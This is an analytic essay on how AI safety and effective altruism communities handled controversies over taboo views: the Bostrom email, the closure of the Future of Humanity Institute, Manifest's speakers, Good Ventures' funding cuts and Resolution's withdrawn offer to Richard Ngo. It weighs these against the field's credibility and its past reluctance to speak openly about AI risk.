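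A defender of Bostrom tried to show how few people could pass the test that critics were applying. Bostrom had lived for about 279,000 hours as an adult. The defender assumed that a person has a 1 in 32,768 chance of doing something equally bad in any given hour, the same as the chance of flipping 15 heads in a row. The chance of never doing it in all those hours is then (1 − 1/32,768)^279,000, or about 0.02%. But the defender made up the hourly rate, and a rate of 1 in 100 million would raise that chance to 99.7%.

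The user who posted Bostrom's apology on the EA Forum knew effective altruists who feared for their professional reputations, and thought donors might reconsider their support. In the comments on *I Support Bostrom*, someone who broadly agreed with the post worried that Bostrom would lose his position. Oxford University told reporters that it condemned the views in the email in the strongest possible terms, and it opened an investigation. In August 2023, after seven months, it told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, so the finding gave Oxford no reason to dismiss him.

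### A statement that pleased few people

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences, responded on 12 January with a one-paragraph statement. *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (Hashim, 2023) says that effective altruism is based on the belief that all people count equally, and condemns Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words".

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, harshly criticised the statement because it did not link to the email or the apology, or make clear which of them it condemned. The distinction mattered because many effective altruists found the email appalling but the apology reasonable. Habryka also objected to an organisation announcing beliefs that its staff might not share. He agreed that most effective altruists think people count roughly equally, but denied that this was one of the movement's core beliefs.

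Part of that disagreement was about what "count" means. Health economists often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. By this measure, saving a 20-year-old usually does more good than saving an 80-year-old, which Habryka took to mean that the two people count unequally. Amber Dawn, another forum user, replied that the same improvement in wellbeing matters equally whoever receives it, and that young people have more to lose.

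Hashim said CEA had meant what Dawn described, and CEA edited its introduction to effective altruism to make this clearer. He explained that he had written the paragraph as a quote for journalists and that posting it to the community was a mistake. CEA had intended to condemn the email, and he apologised for the ambiguity. He also said many members had told him they were glad CEA had said something.

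The episode shows that trying to limit reputational damage can alienate a community's own members. Habryka wrote that hardly anything CEA had produced had made him feel so alienated from the community. His criticism scored 177 on the forum and Dawn's reply scored 187, while the statement scored 5. The forum gives some users' votes more weight than others', so the scores are not a count of people, but neither side was a tiny minority. Habryka and Hashim both continued to work in AI safety or write about it. Nobody has shown how many less prominent members left over the email, the apology or the statement.

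### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford closed fifteen months after the email became public. People who remember the two events together may assume that one caused the other, but the institute's troubles began much earlier:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Oxford's philosophy faculty gets a new chair, and FHI staff find relations with it getting worse |
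| 2020 | The faculty stops FHI from hiring or raising money |
| August 2021 | Owen Cotton-Barratt, who set up its programme for young researchers, resigns and criticises Bostrom's management |
| January 2023 | Bostrom publishes the email and his apology |
| August 2023 | Oxford tells Bostrom it does not consider him a racist |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining staff's contracts |
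| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

The institute and the faculty had irritated each other for years. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI staff invented a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into their account. The faculty, for its part, complained that staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments, and that it had once ended up paying for a guest's SIM card that FHI had forgotten to cancel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former employee, thought FHI had badly harmed itself by being uncooperative.

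Some of this bureaucracy did serious harm even when no scandal was involved. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, wanted to expand a COVID-19 forecasting project to cover the whole world and warn of second waves. A donor offered to pay for it, but the university's procedures made the grant too hard to accept, so the expansion never happened. Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter reached the faculty, which he had not intended, and Bostrom estimated that it set the institute back administratively by about a year.

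The freeze started more than two years before the email surfaced, so the email cannot have caused it. The email could still have contributed to the decision in late 2023. This is speculation, but a university official who might once have stepped in to save the institute would have had less reason to do so after a racism scandal, even one that ended in Bostrom's favour. The Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in its closing statement, and Oxford gave no reason in a statement quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* quotes Bostrom describing "death by bureaucracy" and his colleague Anders Sandberg describing suffocation by bureaucracy. Both men were in a good position to know, though they had reason to prefer this explanation to one involving the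 email.

FHI had another reputational problem, unrelated to race. Elon Musk praised Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014 and later provided the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. Ough writes in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) that people eventually held Musk's enthusiasm against the institute. An association that brings an organisation money and attention can embarrass it ten years later, and avoiding taboo claims would not have prevented this.

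### Manifest and its speakers

The second controversy was about whom to invite to Manifest, an annual conference on forecasting and prediction markets, where users bet on future events. Manifold, a company that runs such a market, held the conference in June 2024 at Lighthaven, the Berkeley venue owned by Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure.

Two of the most disputed speakers were Richard Hanania and Jonathan Anomaly. Hanania, a political writer, had published racist articles under a pseudonym more than a decade earlier, and disowned them after HuffPost identified him in 2023. Anomaly, a philosopher, wrote *Defending Eugenics* (2018), a paper that argues for letting parents choose their children's traits and encouraging them to choose well.

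A week after the conference, the *Guardian* published an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston headlined *Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back*. It described Lighthaven as a venue that had hosted people linked to scientific racism, and reported that the bankruptcy estate of FTX, Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency exchange, wanted to recover about $5 million that FTX had given towards Lightcone's work. The $5 million claim was not a cost of the controversy, although the headline made the two sound connected. The estate was collecting money for FTX's creditors and would have pursued Lightcone whoever had spoken at Manifest.

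Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, defended the invitations in an EA Forum post, *Why so many "racists" at Manifest?* (2024). He argued that the disputed speakers were a small part of the programme and that the organisers had invited people because they were interesting, not for their views on race. Hanania, for example, had long promoted prediction markets, and his think tank had run a forecasting tournament on Manifold. Chen wanted people with very different politics to talk to one another at the conference, and he noted that attendees had rated it highly.

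An anonymous attendee was less positive in *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*. They enjoyed parts of the weekend but were disturbed by how much sympathy for eugenics and race science they found. Other attendees said they heard nothing of the kind. Both accounts may be accurate, since many sessions ran at once, so attendees had different experiences, and people who know a subject is welcome are more likely to bring it up.

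The argument about numbers did not address part of the critics' concern. Even a few speakers known for discussing race could start the kind of spiral that titotal described, by attracting their fans and putting off people who dislike the subject. High ratings from attendees do not rule this out, because people who stayed away because of the speaker list did not rate the event.

Manifest returned to Lighthaven in 2025 despite the bad publicity. The organisers have not published an estimate of how many people the speakers attracted or put off. The clearest documented harms are a hostile article in a major newspaper and a long argument within the community, partly about whether the article was fair.

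### Good Ventures narrows its giving

Later that June, Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, announced a decision that mattered much more to the field's finances. It would stop funding several areas recommended by Open Philanthropy, its main adviser and the largest funder of AI safety. These areas received a small share of Good Ventures' money, but some had hardly any other large donors. People in the affected fields reported that the areas included wild animal and invertebrate welfare, the possible moral status of digital minds, and parts of rationalist community building.

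In EA Forum comments about the decision, Moskovitz said that supporting a cause used up his limited energy, attention and reputation as well as his money. But he resisted the idea that he was simply afraid of journalists. When he wrote about reducing his "attack surface", he said, he was thinking of attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to argue about where he drew each line. He told Habryka that he was trying to live by his own values again. He also hoped that other donors would support the work he was leaving.

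Manifest was probably one of a longer series of events that made Moskovitz reluctant to answer for the rationalist community, rather than the sole cause of the announcement, which came within days of it. He had already seen from the collapse of FTX how much trouble a close association could bring. A foundation is unlikely to reconsider its giving across several fields in less than a week, and a dispute about Hanania does little to explain why it would stop funding shrimp welfare.

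Habryka thought that concern about reputation was the main reason for the withdrawal. In November 2024 Lightcone asked the public for $3 million to cover the following year, in part because it could no longer expect grants from Good Ventures. The lost funding is the best candidate for a large financial cost of the community's openness to controversial people. Nobody outside Good Ventures can tell how much of the loss was due to this openness, because Moskovitz had other disagreements with rationalists and Habryka had persistently criticized effective altruism's leaders.

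If donors leave because of a few speakers, an organisation can win them back by choosing different speakers, but a rule about taboo subjects won't help much if they leave because they no longer share its values or no longer want responsibility for its decisions. Moskovitz's comments fit the second explanation at least as well as the first.

### Richard Ngo's job offer

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. The following year, it funded Resolution, the organisation at the centre of the third controversy. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the $160 million it approved for Resolution as its largest ever AI safety grant, and Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names Coefficient Giving as its only initial funder. Resolution's founders included Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist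 at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who had given up a tenured post to work on alignment. Resolution wanted 40 to 80 staff within two years, so it had to recruit heavily.

Richard Ngo has published the only detailed account of what happened next. Neither Irving nor Jesse Hoogland, another of Resolution's leaders, appears to have made a public statement about it. By Ngo's account:

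1. Ngo had informal conversations with Hoogland, Murfet and Irving, who already knew him. They offered him a post as a staff research scientist, with no responsibility for managing anyone, and he signed.
2. A few days later he told Hoogland about a politics curriculum he had been running. He suggested running it again before he started the job, so that nobody would think it was part of his work for Resolution.
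3. Hoogland pointed out some controversial parts of the curriculum and arranged a meeting. Ngo offered to discuss ways to protect Resolution, such as leaving its name off his Twitter profile, and said he would not hold it to its commitments if it wanted to reconsider.
4. Ngo expected a request not to run the curriculum. Instead, Hoogland and Murfet told him they wanted to withdraw the offer.
5. Irving later told him that his tweets were a bigger concern than the curriculum. Irving wanted to hire academics who were new to alignment, and feared that they might not join if they heard about the tweets.

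The curriculum covered racial IQ differences, anti-White racism and the feminisation of academia. It also included rationalist essays, material inspired by the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, and what Ngo called "hippie-inspired stuff" about beliefs as emotional strategies. One LessWrong commenter noted that its readings included an essay by Nathan Cofnas calling for a "hereditarian revolution". Assigning an essay doesn't mean agreeing with it, but the reading list might put off a prospective colleague before they find out whether the essay was endorsed.

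Irving said he would have made the same decision about equivalent left-wing posts. Ngo did not get the impression that any particular academic had objected to him. The reported reason was therefore a prediction about how people would react. Resolution may have had little evidence for it beyond its leaders' knowledge of the people they hoped to hire, though that knowledge may have been very good.

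Ngo gave Resolution credit for making the offer despite knowing he was controversial, and regretted not mentioning the curriculum before he accepted. But he thought the withdrawal was wrong in principle and bad for Resolution's research. He argued that an organisation that gives in to vague worries about potential hires might also give in to pressure when governments and companies are fighting over AI. He thought this would be especially dangerous if Resolution's attempt to automate alignment research sped up AI development. He said he could not in good conscience recommend working there. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* reports that in a later retrospective he listed trading clear political thinking for conformity as one of the field's mistakes.

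He also thought that Resolution had misjudged its political risks. With a Republican administration in power, he expected a right-wing colleague to be an advantage and standard effective altruist views to be a bigger liability than anything he had tweeted. Such a colleague would help with government officials, but they were not the people Irving was worried about. An opinion that appeals to officials in Washington may put off a university mathematics department, so an organisation has to decide whose goodwill it needs most.

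### Holding a hypothesis and sharing an insult

Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about what Ngo had done to make Resolution nervous. One found some of his attitudes "very distasteful" and thought it was right to worry about him representing the organisation or putting off its staff. Zack M. Davis asked for an example, and said that if the problem was that Ngo thought racial groups might differ genetically in cognitive ability, that was a hypothesis about the world and not an attitude.

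The commenter replied that many people on LessWrong find taboo hypotheses plausible, and that the problem was instead Ngo's willingness to repost accounts such as Department of Deportations, which campaigns against immigration. Other users then discussed some of the account's posts, which disparaged Black people and women. One reader thought one of the posts seemed to be a threat. The first commenter objected much more to the cruelty, the racial hostility and the lack of interest in truth than to the account's support for deportation.

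Ngo answered that he believed he had reposted the account only once and had not known what else it published. He agreed that the other posts were distasteful and said he would not have shared them, though he thought many contained some truth. He refused to call them reprehensible because he believed the left now exploits such liberal norms for illiberal purposes. He later admitted his first replies had been defensive and that he should have looked at the account before asking what was wrong with it.

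Employers can usefully distinguish between a hypothesis and an insult. Colleagues can ask for evidence for a hypothesis and point out mistakes in it. A hostile joke about a racial group gives them nothing to test, and a Black colleague who sees it on someone's profile has to guess whether that person shares the hostility. Asking staff not to spread such posts barely restricts free inquiry. But one repost is weak evidence of a person's character, as several of Ngo's critics acknowledged. People share things quickly, often without reading the rest of the account.

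It is less clear that Resolution relied on this distinction. According to Ngo, the only thread Irving cited was Ngo's discussion of different ideas of nationhood, which led to an exchange with the journalist Kelsey Piper. A commenter who read the thread found it polite, abstract and surprisingly tame. Another looked through Ngo's 20 most recent posts and reposts and found more inflammatory material, including a repost about the "Great Replacement", the theory that elites are deliberately replacing White populations with immigrants. This commenter guessed that Irving had cited the nationhood thread because more people had seen it and Ngo had written it himself.

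If the reposts were the problem, many people who support open inquiry could accept the decision. If a civil argument about nationhood was enough, Resolution has a much stricter standard, and few people with unusual political opinions could safely express them if they hoped to work there. If Resolution briefly explained its decision, other applicants would know which standard to expect. But explaining it would also restart the argument, which is a good reason for an employer to keep quiet about a decision involving a named person.

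Some commenters doubted that anyone was really worried about recruits. One argued that people often want to exclude political opponents and cite the feelings of unnamed third parties because that sounds more respectable. Someone else replied that Resolution would hardly have offered Ngo the job if it had wanted to keep out his side. The first commenter answered that its leaders had not seen the curriculum when they made the offer. Ngo's account is consistent with either motive, or with both.

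### How many recruits would have to object?

Estimates of the effect on recruitment varied widely. One commenter, who was sometimes confused by Ngo's politics, thought an organisation that couldn't talk to people like Ngo was excluding about half of America. Another put the loss at no more than 10% of Resolution's potential hires, reasoning that people who work in AI mostly lean left and that those on the right tend to hide it. Neither had data on whom Resolution was trying to hire.

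Losing a candidate also does less harm than losing a researcher, because an employer can usually hire somebody else. If five good candidates refused to work with Ngo, and their replacements were each 10% less productive, Resolution would lose the equivalent of half a researcher. Hiring Ngo would still be worthwhile if he contributed at least that much more than the person who would otherwise fill his post.

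Withdrawing the offer also puts candidates off. If two others turned Resolution down because of how it treated Ngo, the difference between the two policies would be only three candidates, or 0.3 of a researcher on the same assumptions. These numbers are invented to illustrate what Resolution needed to estimate. The answer changes a lot if replacements are scarce. Ngo works on agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and pursue them, and very few people can do this well. Resolution's research would suffer badly without him, and just as badly without a rare specialist who refused to join him.

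A more careful commenter described how Resolution might be right even if Ngo did excellent research and treated everyone well. Other good people might reasonably see his politics as a warning sign because they did not know him as well as the founders did, so an employer could trust someone personally and still decline to hire them. But this would also penalise anyone of good character with a bad reputation, and the employer would be reinforcing a judgement it believed to be mistaken.

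The decision did not visibly slow Resolution's growth, and Astral Codex Ten reported in August 2026 that it was still hiring quickly. But nobody has shown that withdrawing the offer helped Resolution recruit, or that keeping Ngo would have made recruiting harder. The definite harm was to Ngo, who lost the job. Some of the younger and poorer researchers he worried about may now delete their tweets, or avoid applying, without telling anyone why.

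### What surveys can and cannot show

Nobody has published a count of the people deterred from AI safety by open discussion of taboo claims or by penalties for such discussion. Surveys of the community give only indirect evidence.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed effective altruists in December 2022, soon after FTX collapsed. More than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leadership, though most still trusted its organisations. This shows that a scandal can quickly damage trust among people who remain involved. But the FTX scandal was a multibillion-dollar fraud by one of the movement's biggest donors, and the survey came before Bostrom published his offensive 1996 email. There is no reason to expect the email to have damaged trust as much.

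In later surveys, the email's effect is hard to separate from that of other events. Within about three months, effective altruists faced the collapse of FTX, the Bostrom affair and a *Time* magazine report about sexual harassment in the community. A member whose satisfaction fell between autumn 2022 and spring 2023 might have been reacting to any of them. Researchers could ask people which event mattered most, but people are likely to confuse their reactions to events that happened so close together.

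In the regular EA Survey, roughly three-quarters of respondents place themselves on the left or centre-left, and only a few per cent on the right. An organisation that recruits from this group would lose more people by offending the left than the right, which supports Irving's prediction. The figures also support Ngo's complaint, since conservatives may be rare partly because the community has been putting them off for years. The survey cannot show whether this happened or whether the community never attracted conservatives, because it covers only those who remain.

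The same problem affects questions about why people leave. Most former members no longer read the forums and newsletters that advertise the surveys. LessWrong's community surveys, which cover members' politics and backgrounds, can show who uses the site from year to year, but not why someone stopped reading it. People who never joined are even harder to reach. None of these data will include a talented mathematician who lost interest in AI safety after reading one article about Manifest, or one who heard about Ngo and decided the field was closed to people with unfashionable opinions.

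### Experiments on guilt by association

Psychologists have found that people can judge someone by the company they keep even when the association is trivial. For *The Weight of Obesity in Evaluating Others* (2003), Michelle Hebl and Laura Mannix asked participants to evaluate a male job applicant sitting beside either an overweight woman or a woman of average weight. Participants rated him lower when the woman was overweight, even when they had no reason to think the two knew each other well.

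Observers have better grounds for judging Manifest by its speakers or Resolution by its staff than Hebl and Mannix's participants had for judging a job applicant by the person beside him in a waiting room, because the applicant did not choose who sat there. But the participants knew little else about the applicant. A researcher considering a job at Resolution can read its papers and talk to its staff, so one colleague's tweets should have less influence. The experiment makes it plausible that association matters, but it does not show how much it would matter to someone with better information.

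Political differences also affect hiring and pay. For *Does Politics Influence Hiring?* (2015), Karen Gift and Thomas Gift sent 1,200 fictional résumés to employers in a conservative American county and a liberal one. Résumés that revealed support for the locally unpopular party were less likely to get a reply than those that revealed no politics. In *The Economic Consequences of Partisanship in a Polarized Era* (2018), Christopher McConnell and colleagues found that online workers asked for lower wages when the employer shared their politics.

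This suggests that by hiring Ngo, Resolution could lose some recruits or have to pay them a little more. With $160 million, it could probably afford a small premium. But an academic leaving a secure post for an organisation only months old may care more about reputation, because a bad association could make it harder to go back.

For *The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance* (2021), Vanessa Burbano hired people through an online platform and told some of them the employer's position on a law about which bathrooms transgender people could use. Workers who disagreed with the position became less motivated, while those who agreed did not become noticeably more motivated. If the same is true in AI safety, an organisation loses more than it gains by announcing opinions on divisive subjects, whether in a statement like CEA's or an endorsement of the hereditarian hypothesis.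 The study didn't examine what happens when an organisation stays neutral and one of its employees has strong opinions.

To address that case directly, researchers could show academics a description of an alignment job, vary the details about a future colleague, and ask whether they would apply. Some would read only about the colleague's research, some would read that he had discussed the genetics of group differences, and others would read that he had shared hostile posts about a racial group. Another version could mention that the employer had withdrawn an offer over a candidate's politics.

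If 20% of academics would normally apply and a controversial colleague reduced this to 17%, the study would need about 2,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Agent foundations has far too few specialists for that, but there are easily enough university mathematicians and computer scientists, the sort of people Irving hopes to hire, and nobody has yet surveyed them.

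## What the field can credibly say about AI

Unlike the academics Resolution hopes to hire, most legislators and voters can't judge a technical argument about AI. When researchers warn of a catastrophe, this audience mainly has to decide whether to trust them. Listeners trust people less if they keep unpopular opinions to themselves or are connected with opinions the listeners find repugnant. Discussing taboo subjects openly may reduce the first kind of distrust, but it makes the second worse.

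### Reticence and repugnance

Suppose you think a new AI model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and you ask someone who has tested it. A frank tester reports 90% of real dangers and raises a false alarm about 5% of safe models. A reticent tester, afraid of causing trouble, reports only 20% of real dangers and raises a false alarm about 1% of safe models. With these invented numbers, your estimate of the danger should change as follows:

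| Tester | If the tester has no concerns | If the tester raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 3% | 82% |
| Reticent | 17% | 83% |

If a tester is known to be reticent, their reassurance is almost worthless, but their warnings are no less credible, because someone who hates causing trouble probably had a good reason to speak. AI safety researchers have mostly issued warnings so far. A reputation for reticence will hurt them more when they want people to believe good news, such as that a model is safe to release or that a treaty is working.

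When people find something a researcher says repugnant, they give less weight to the researcher's warnings and reassurances about AI. A listener might think a danger 80% likely if they fully trusted the researcher describing it, and 10% likely if they ignored the researcher. With 60% trust, their estimate is 52%. If they then read something by the researcher that disgusts them but tells them nothing new about AI, and their trust falls to 40%, their estimate falls to 38%.

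A good record may not help if the audience never hears about it. Scott Aaronson (2021) complained that the *New York Times* article about Scott Alexander had started from the rationalists' early, correct warnings about COVID-19, but that the published version omitted them. Readers instead learned about Alexander's connections to controversial people.

Whether AI is dangerous doesn't depend on the field's alleged roots in eugenics. But *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes critics who think those roots undermine the field's moral and intellectual legitimacy. Listeners who can't follow the technical argument have to judge it mostly by what they know about the people making it.

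Withholding an opinion damages researchers' credibility most when listeners notice and think the opinion bears on what they are hearing. A senator who discovers that a company's staff privately fear human extinction has good reason to discount their earlier testimony about the benefits of AI. The same senator probably doesn't know that alignment researchers avoid discussing racial IQ gaps, and wouldn't think it told them much about AI. An opinion that listeners find repugnant damages credibility most when many of them find out about it and can't check the speaker's claims for themselves. Voters can't check an estimate of the chance of catastrophe the way a cryptographer can check a proof by someone they detest.

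Whether frankness about a taboo subject builds trust also depends on the audience. If it raises trust by 10 points among listeners who admire it and lowers trust by 20 points among those it offends, average trust rises only when more than two-thirds of the audience are admirers. Some discussions on LessWrong may meet that condition, but a parliament is very unlikely to.

### What researchers would not say about AI

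The field has also kept quiet about AI itself. A former communications and policy worker at DeepMind described one case in a comment on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), the second part of a retrospective on alignment. When journalists or others asked about existential risk, the company guided researchers to dismiss such fears as science-fiction alarmism, say that its AI would be safe by design, and talk about health or climate instead. The worker blamed middle managers who didn't realise that human-level AI might be close, rather than the company's leaders. Relaxing the rule took months of internal argument.

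Eliezer Yudkowsky ignored this kind of caution in March 2023, when he wrote in *Time* that building superhuman AI would likely kill everyone on Earth. When a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about the article, people in the briefing room laughed. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Anyone who remembered DeepMind's earlier answers could reasonably wonder whether its leaders had changed their minds or its staff had been giving misleading reassurances.

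Many people working on AI policy still softened their message in private meetings. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to this in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argued that officials will treat a concern as embarrassing if the speaker seems embarrassed by it. That September, he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It became a bestseller, and Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve, recommended it.

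By May 2025, ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, had briefed more than 70 British politicians about the risk of extinction from AI. By December, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Politicians lose little by signing a statement, and the government had repeatedly delayed its promised AI bill. But the campaign shows that a politician can endorse a warning about extinction without being ridiculed.

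Proposals to slow AI down met similar resistance. Scott Alexander explained in 2022 that safety researchers and the people building advanced AI belonged to the same social circle, as if environmentalists and oil executives went to the same parties. Safety researchers feared that if they fought the companies, the companies would stop cooperating with them. In December 2022 Katja Grace, who ran the research group AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She was puzzled that her colleagues would consider building a godlike machine to save the world but thought it too ambitious to ask people to build dangerous machines more slowly. She pointed out that societies had held back other technologies, such as human cloning.

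Three months later, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a six-month pause. Bristow and colleagues report that it drew more than 30,000 signatures. No leading company paused, but Americans supported a pause by 69% to 13% in a YouGov survey that spring and by 51% to 25% in one by Rethink Priorities. People who had kept quiet because they expected the public to find the proposal absurd were wrong about public opinion.

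These campaigns were only part of the reason opinion changed. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. ChatGPT became famous over the same period, and millions of people could see for themselves what AI could do. Its release probably did more than any article to make the warnings plausible, but it helped that researchers were willing to explain the danger when people became interested.

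Criticising AI companies carried a different risk, because they employed many safety researchers and their friends. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After Kelsey Piper reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Kokotajlo's refusal raised his standing, and in 2025 Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo wrote with several colleagues.

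The argument for keeping quiet was better for capabilities research, the work that makes AI more powerful, because publishing a new idea could help someone build dangerous AI sooner. In *Self-censorship is probably bad for epistemology*, DaemonicSigil (2023) agreed that nobody should publish a design for a powerful AI system but thought LessWrong had become far too cautious. Its users avoided mentioning published papers they thought important, or saying what human-level AI might need, which made it hard to reason together about the problem they were trying to solve. DaemonicSigil proposed sharing ideas within trusted groups or showing some posts only to established members.

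Jan Kulveit, who leads an alignment group in Prague, described what happened when his group exercised this kind of restraint. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them somewhere to write down their thoughts. It published nothing about these ideas and worked on other problems. AI companies developed similar ideas anyway, and hardly anyone knew that Kulveit's group had held back. Someone suggested that researchers publish a cryptographic hash of each secret idea and reveal the idea once it was no longer dangerous. But this would prove only that they had written the idea down earlier. To show that the idea was good, they might have to run the experiments they were trying to avoid.

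### Do these cases support speaking about race?

The arguments for speaking openly mostly support speaking about AI. Researchers who hid their fear of extinction misled people about the subject they were advising them on. Few others could have spoken in their place, because most experts on advanced AI worked in AI safety or for AI companies. Anyone who wants to learn about race and IQ can read psychologists and geneticists, who know the subject much better than AI safety researchers do.

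Researchers who spoke frankly about AI also had a sympathetic audience, because many Americans were already uneasy about it. A researcher who endorsed the hereditarian hypothesis, by contrast, would be telling most audiences something that they find offensive and that most geneticists reject.

Advocates of open discussion can still argue that people in the field repeatedly expected more ridicule than they got in these cases, and may be making the same mistake about race. The controversies over Nick Bostrom, Manifest and Resolution did less measurable damage than many people predicted. This is a good reason to ask for evidence when someone predicts disaster, but it doesn't give AI researchers a reason to bring up race, while they had an obvious reason to talk about extinction.

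### Ngo's case against the alignment community

Ngo's retrospective, published on 23 August 2026, is mainly about power. He argues that people who joined AI companies to make AI safe ended up accelerating its development, and that their colleagues were too frightened or too polite to object.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that rate highly. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and others saw this as a step towards supervising systems more capable than humans. It also made chatbots much more useful. OpenAI's raters preferred a model trained this way to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Beth Barnes, who evaluates AI systems, suspected that the smaller model had partly learned those raters' tastes. Alignment researchers also worked on WebGPT, which could search the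 internet, because they hoped that looking things up would make models more honest. One researcher described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without web access.

Researchers often justified this work by warning of an "overhang". They argued that if the world held back now, unused chips and ideas would build up until somebody exploited them all at once, so gradual progress might be safer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a version of this argument about computing power. Ngo, who worked there, says he stopped believing it only when he learned that Altman wanted to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the computing power Altman had claimed to worry about.

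Ngo includes himself among the people who failed to speak up. While writing the retrospective, he found that he had once strongly downvoted a LessWrong post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He thinks he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He says the worst problems arise when employees never criticise their employer and outsiders trust the employer because they don't know this.

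He argues that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended shouldn't have great power, and neither should a community that won't hold them to account. He doesn't claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world, because he thinks nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. He wants researchers to say publicly what would change their minds about a strategy, and to admit it when events prove them wrong.

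Kulveit replied that the community rewards the wrong people for this to happen. Kokotajlo is famous for leaving OpenAI with integrity, but someone wise enough never to join would have had no dramatic exit and much less influence. Most people also can't keep giving up money and status. They gradually come to believe whatever makes a well-paid job seem acceptable, and being intelligent mainly helps them find cleverer excuses. Ngo answered that a small group with high standards could still achieve a lot, as the early rationalists had.

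Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to supervise advanced AI, said he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano. He was willing to rethink his career if those choices had made things worse, but thought Ngo had counted the harms of alignment research without properly counting its benefits. For example, today's models usually don't cause the havoc they could, and people can read something close to their reasoning. Ngo attributed most of the good news to luck, and compared safety researchers at AI companies to engineers who tried to prevent the First World War by making more accurate weapons. Marks accepted that such engineers might reduce civilian deaths while also making their army more effective.

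Marks also described his policy for public statements. He talks mainly about subjects he knows well and doesn't denounce or promote groups, because he wants readers to take his words at face value rather than as moves in a power struggle. This helps people believe him when he writes about AI, and it doesn't require him to hide anything relevant. But someone who followed this policy strictly would be less helpful to readers who want to know whether Anthropic is trustworthy, which is why Ngo wants employees to be more outspoken.

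This part of Ngo's argument has little to do with race. Someone can accept everything he says about deference to AI companies and still think a forum should avoid *The Bell Curve*. But he connects the two subjects when he says LessWrong users paid too little attention to internet censorship because it mostly affected right-wingers they disliked. One user answered that they had ignored it because nobody had told them it was important. Ngo replied that academics used to say the same about advanced AI.

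### Did caution push the field towards the Democrats?

In his message to Resolution in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo wrote that if AI safety had taken a more principled, truth-seeking stance ten years earlier, people working on AI governance would have been less likely to side with the Democrats in a way that alienated Donald Trump's supporters. This combines three claims: that the field leaned towards the Democrats, that this alienated Trump's side, and that fear of taboo subjects caused the lean.

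There is plenty of evidence for the first. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation was long the field's main funder, pledged $20 million to help defeat Trump in 2016. In 2022 a group funded by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting an effective altruist in a Democratic primary in Oregon. Open Philanthropy paid for fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies while Joe Biden was president, and Christiano joined his administration's AI Safety Institute. *Eric Neyman's Shortform* names two Democrats, Scott Wiener of California and Alex Bores of New York, as the country's two biggest legislative champions of AI safety.

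Some of Trump's officials treated AI safety as a project of their opponents. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they said imposed left-wing ideas, and Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. Critics also pointed to the former Biden officials the company had hired. In February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told federal agencies to stop using its products.

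Partisanship wasn't the only reason for these attacks. The fight in February 2026 started because Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and a company run by Republicans might have angered the administration by refusing the same thing. Technology investors who helped fund Trump's campaign also had a financial interest in avoiding regulation. Opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, called it the work of "nanny-state Democrats", according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. But Elon Musk endorsed the bill, and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in 2024.

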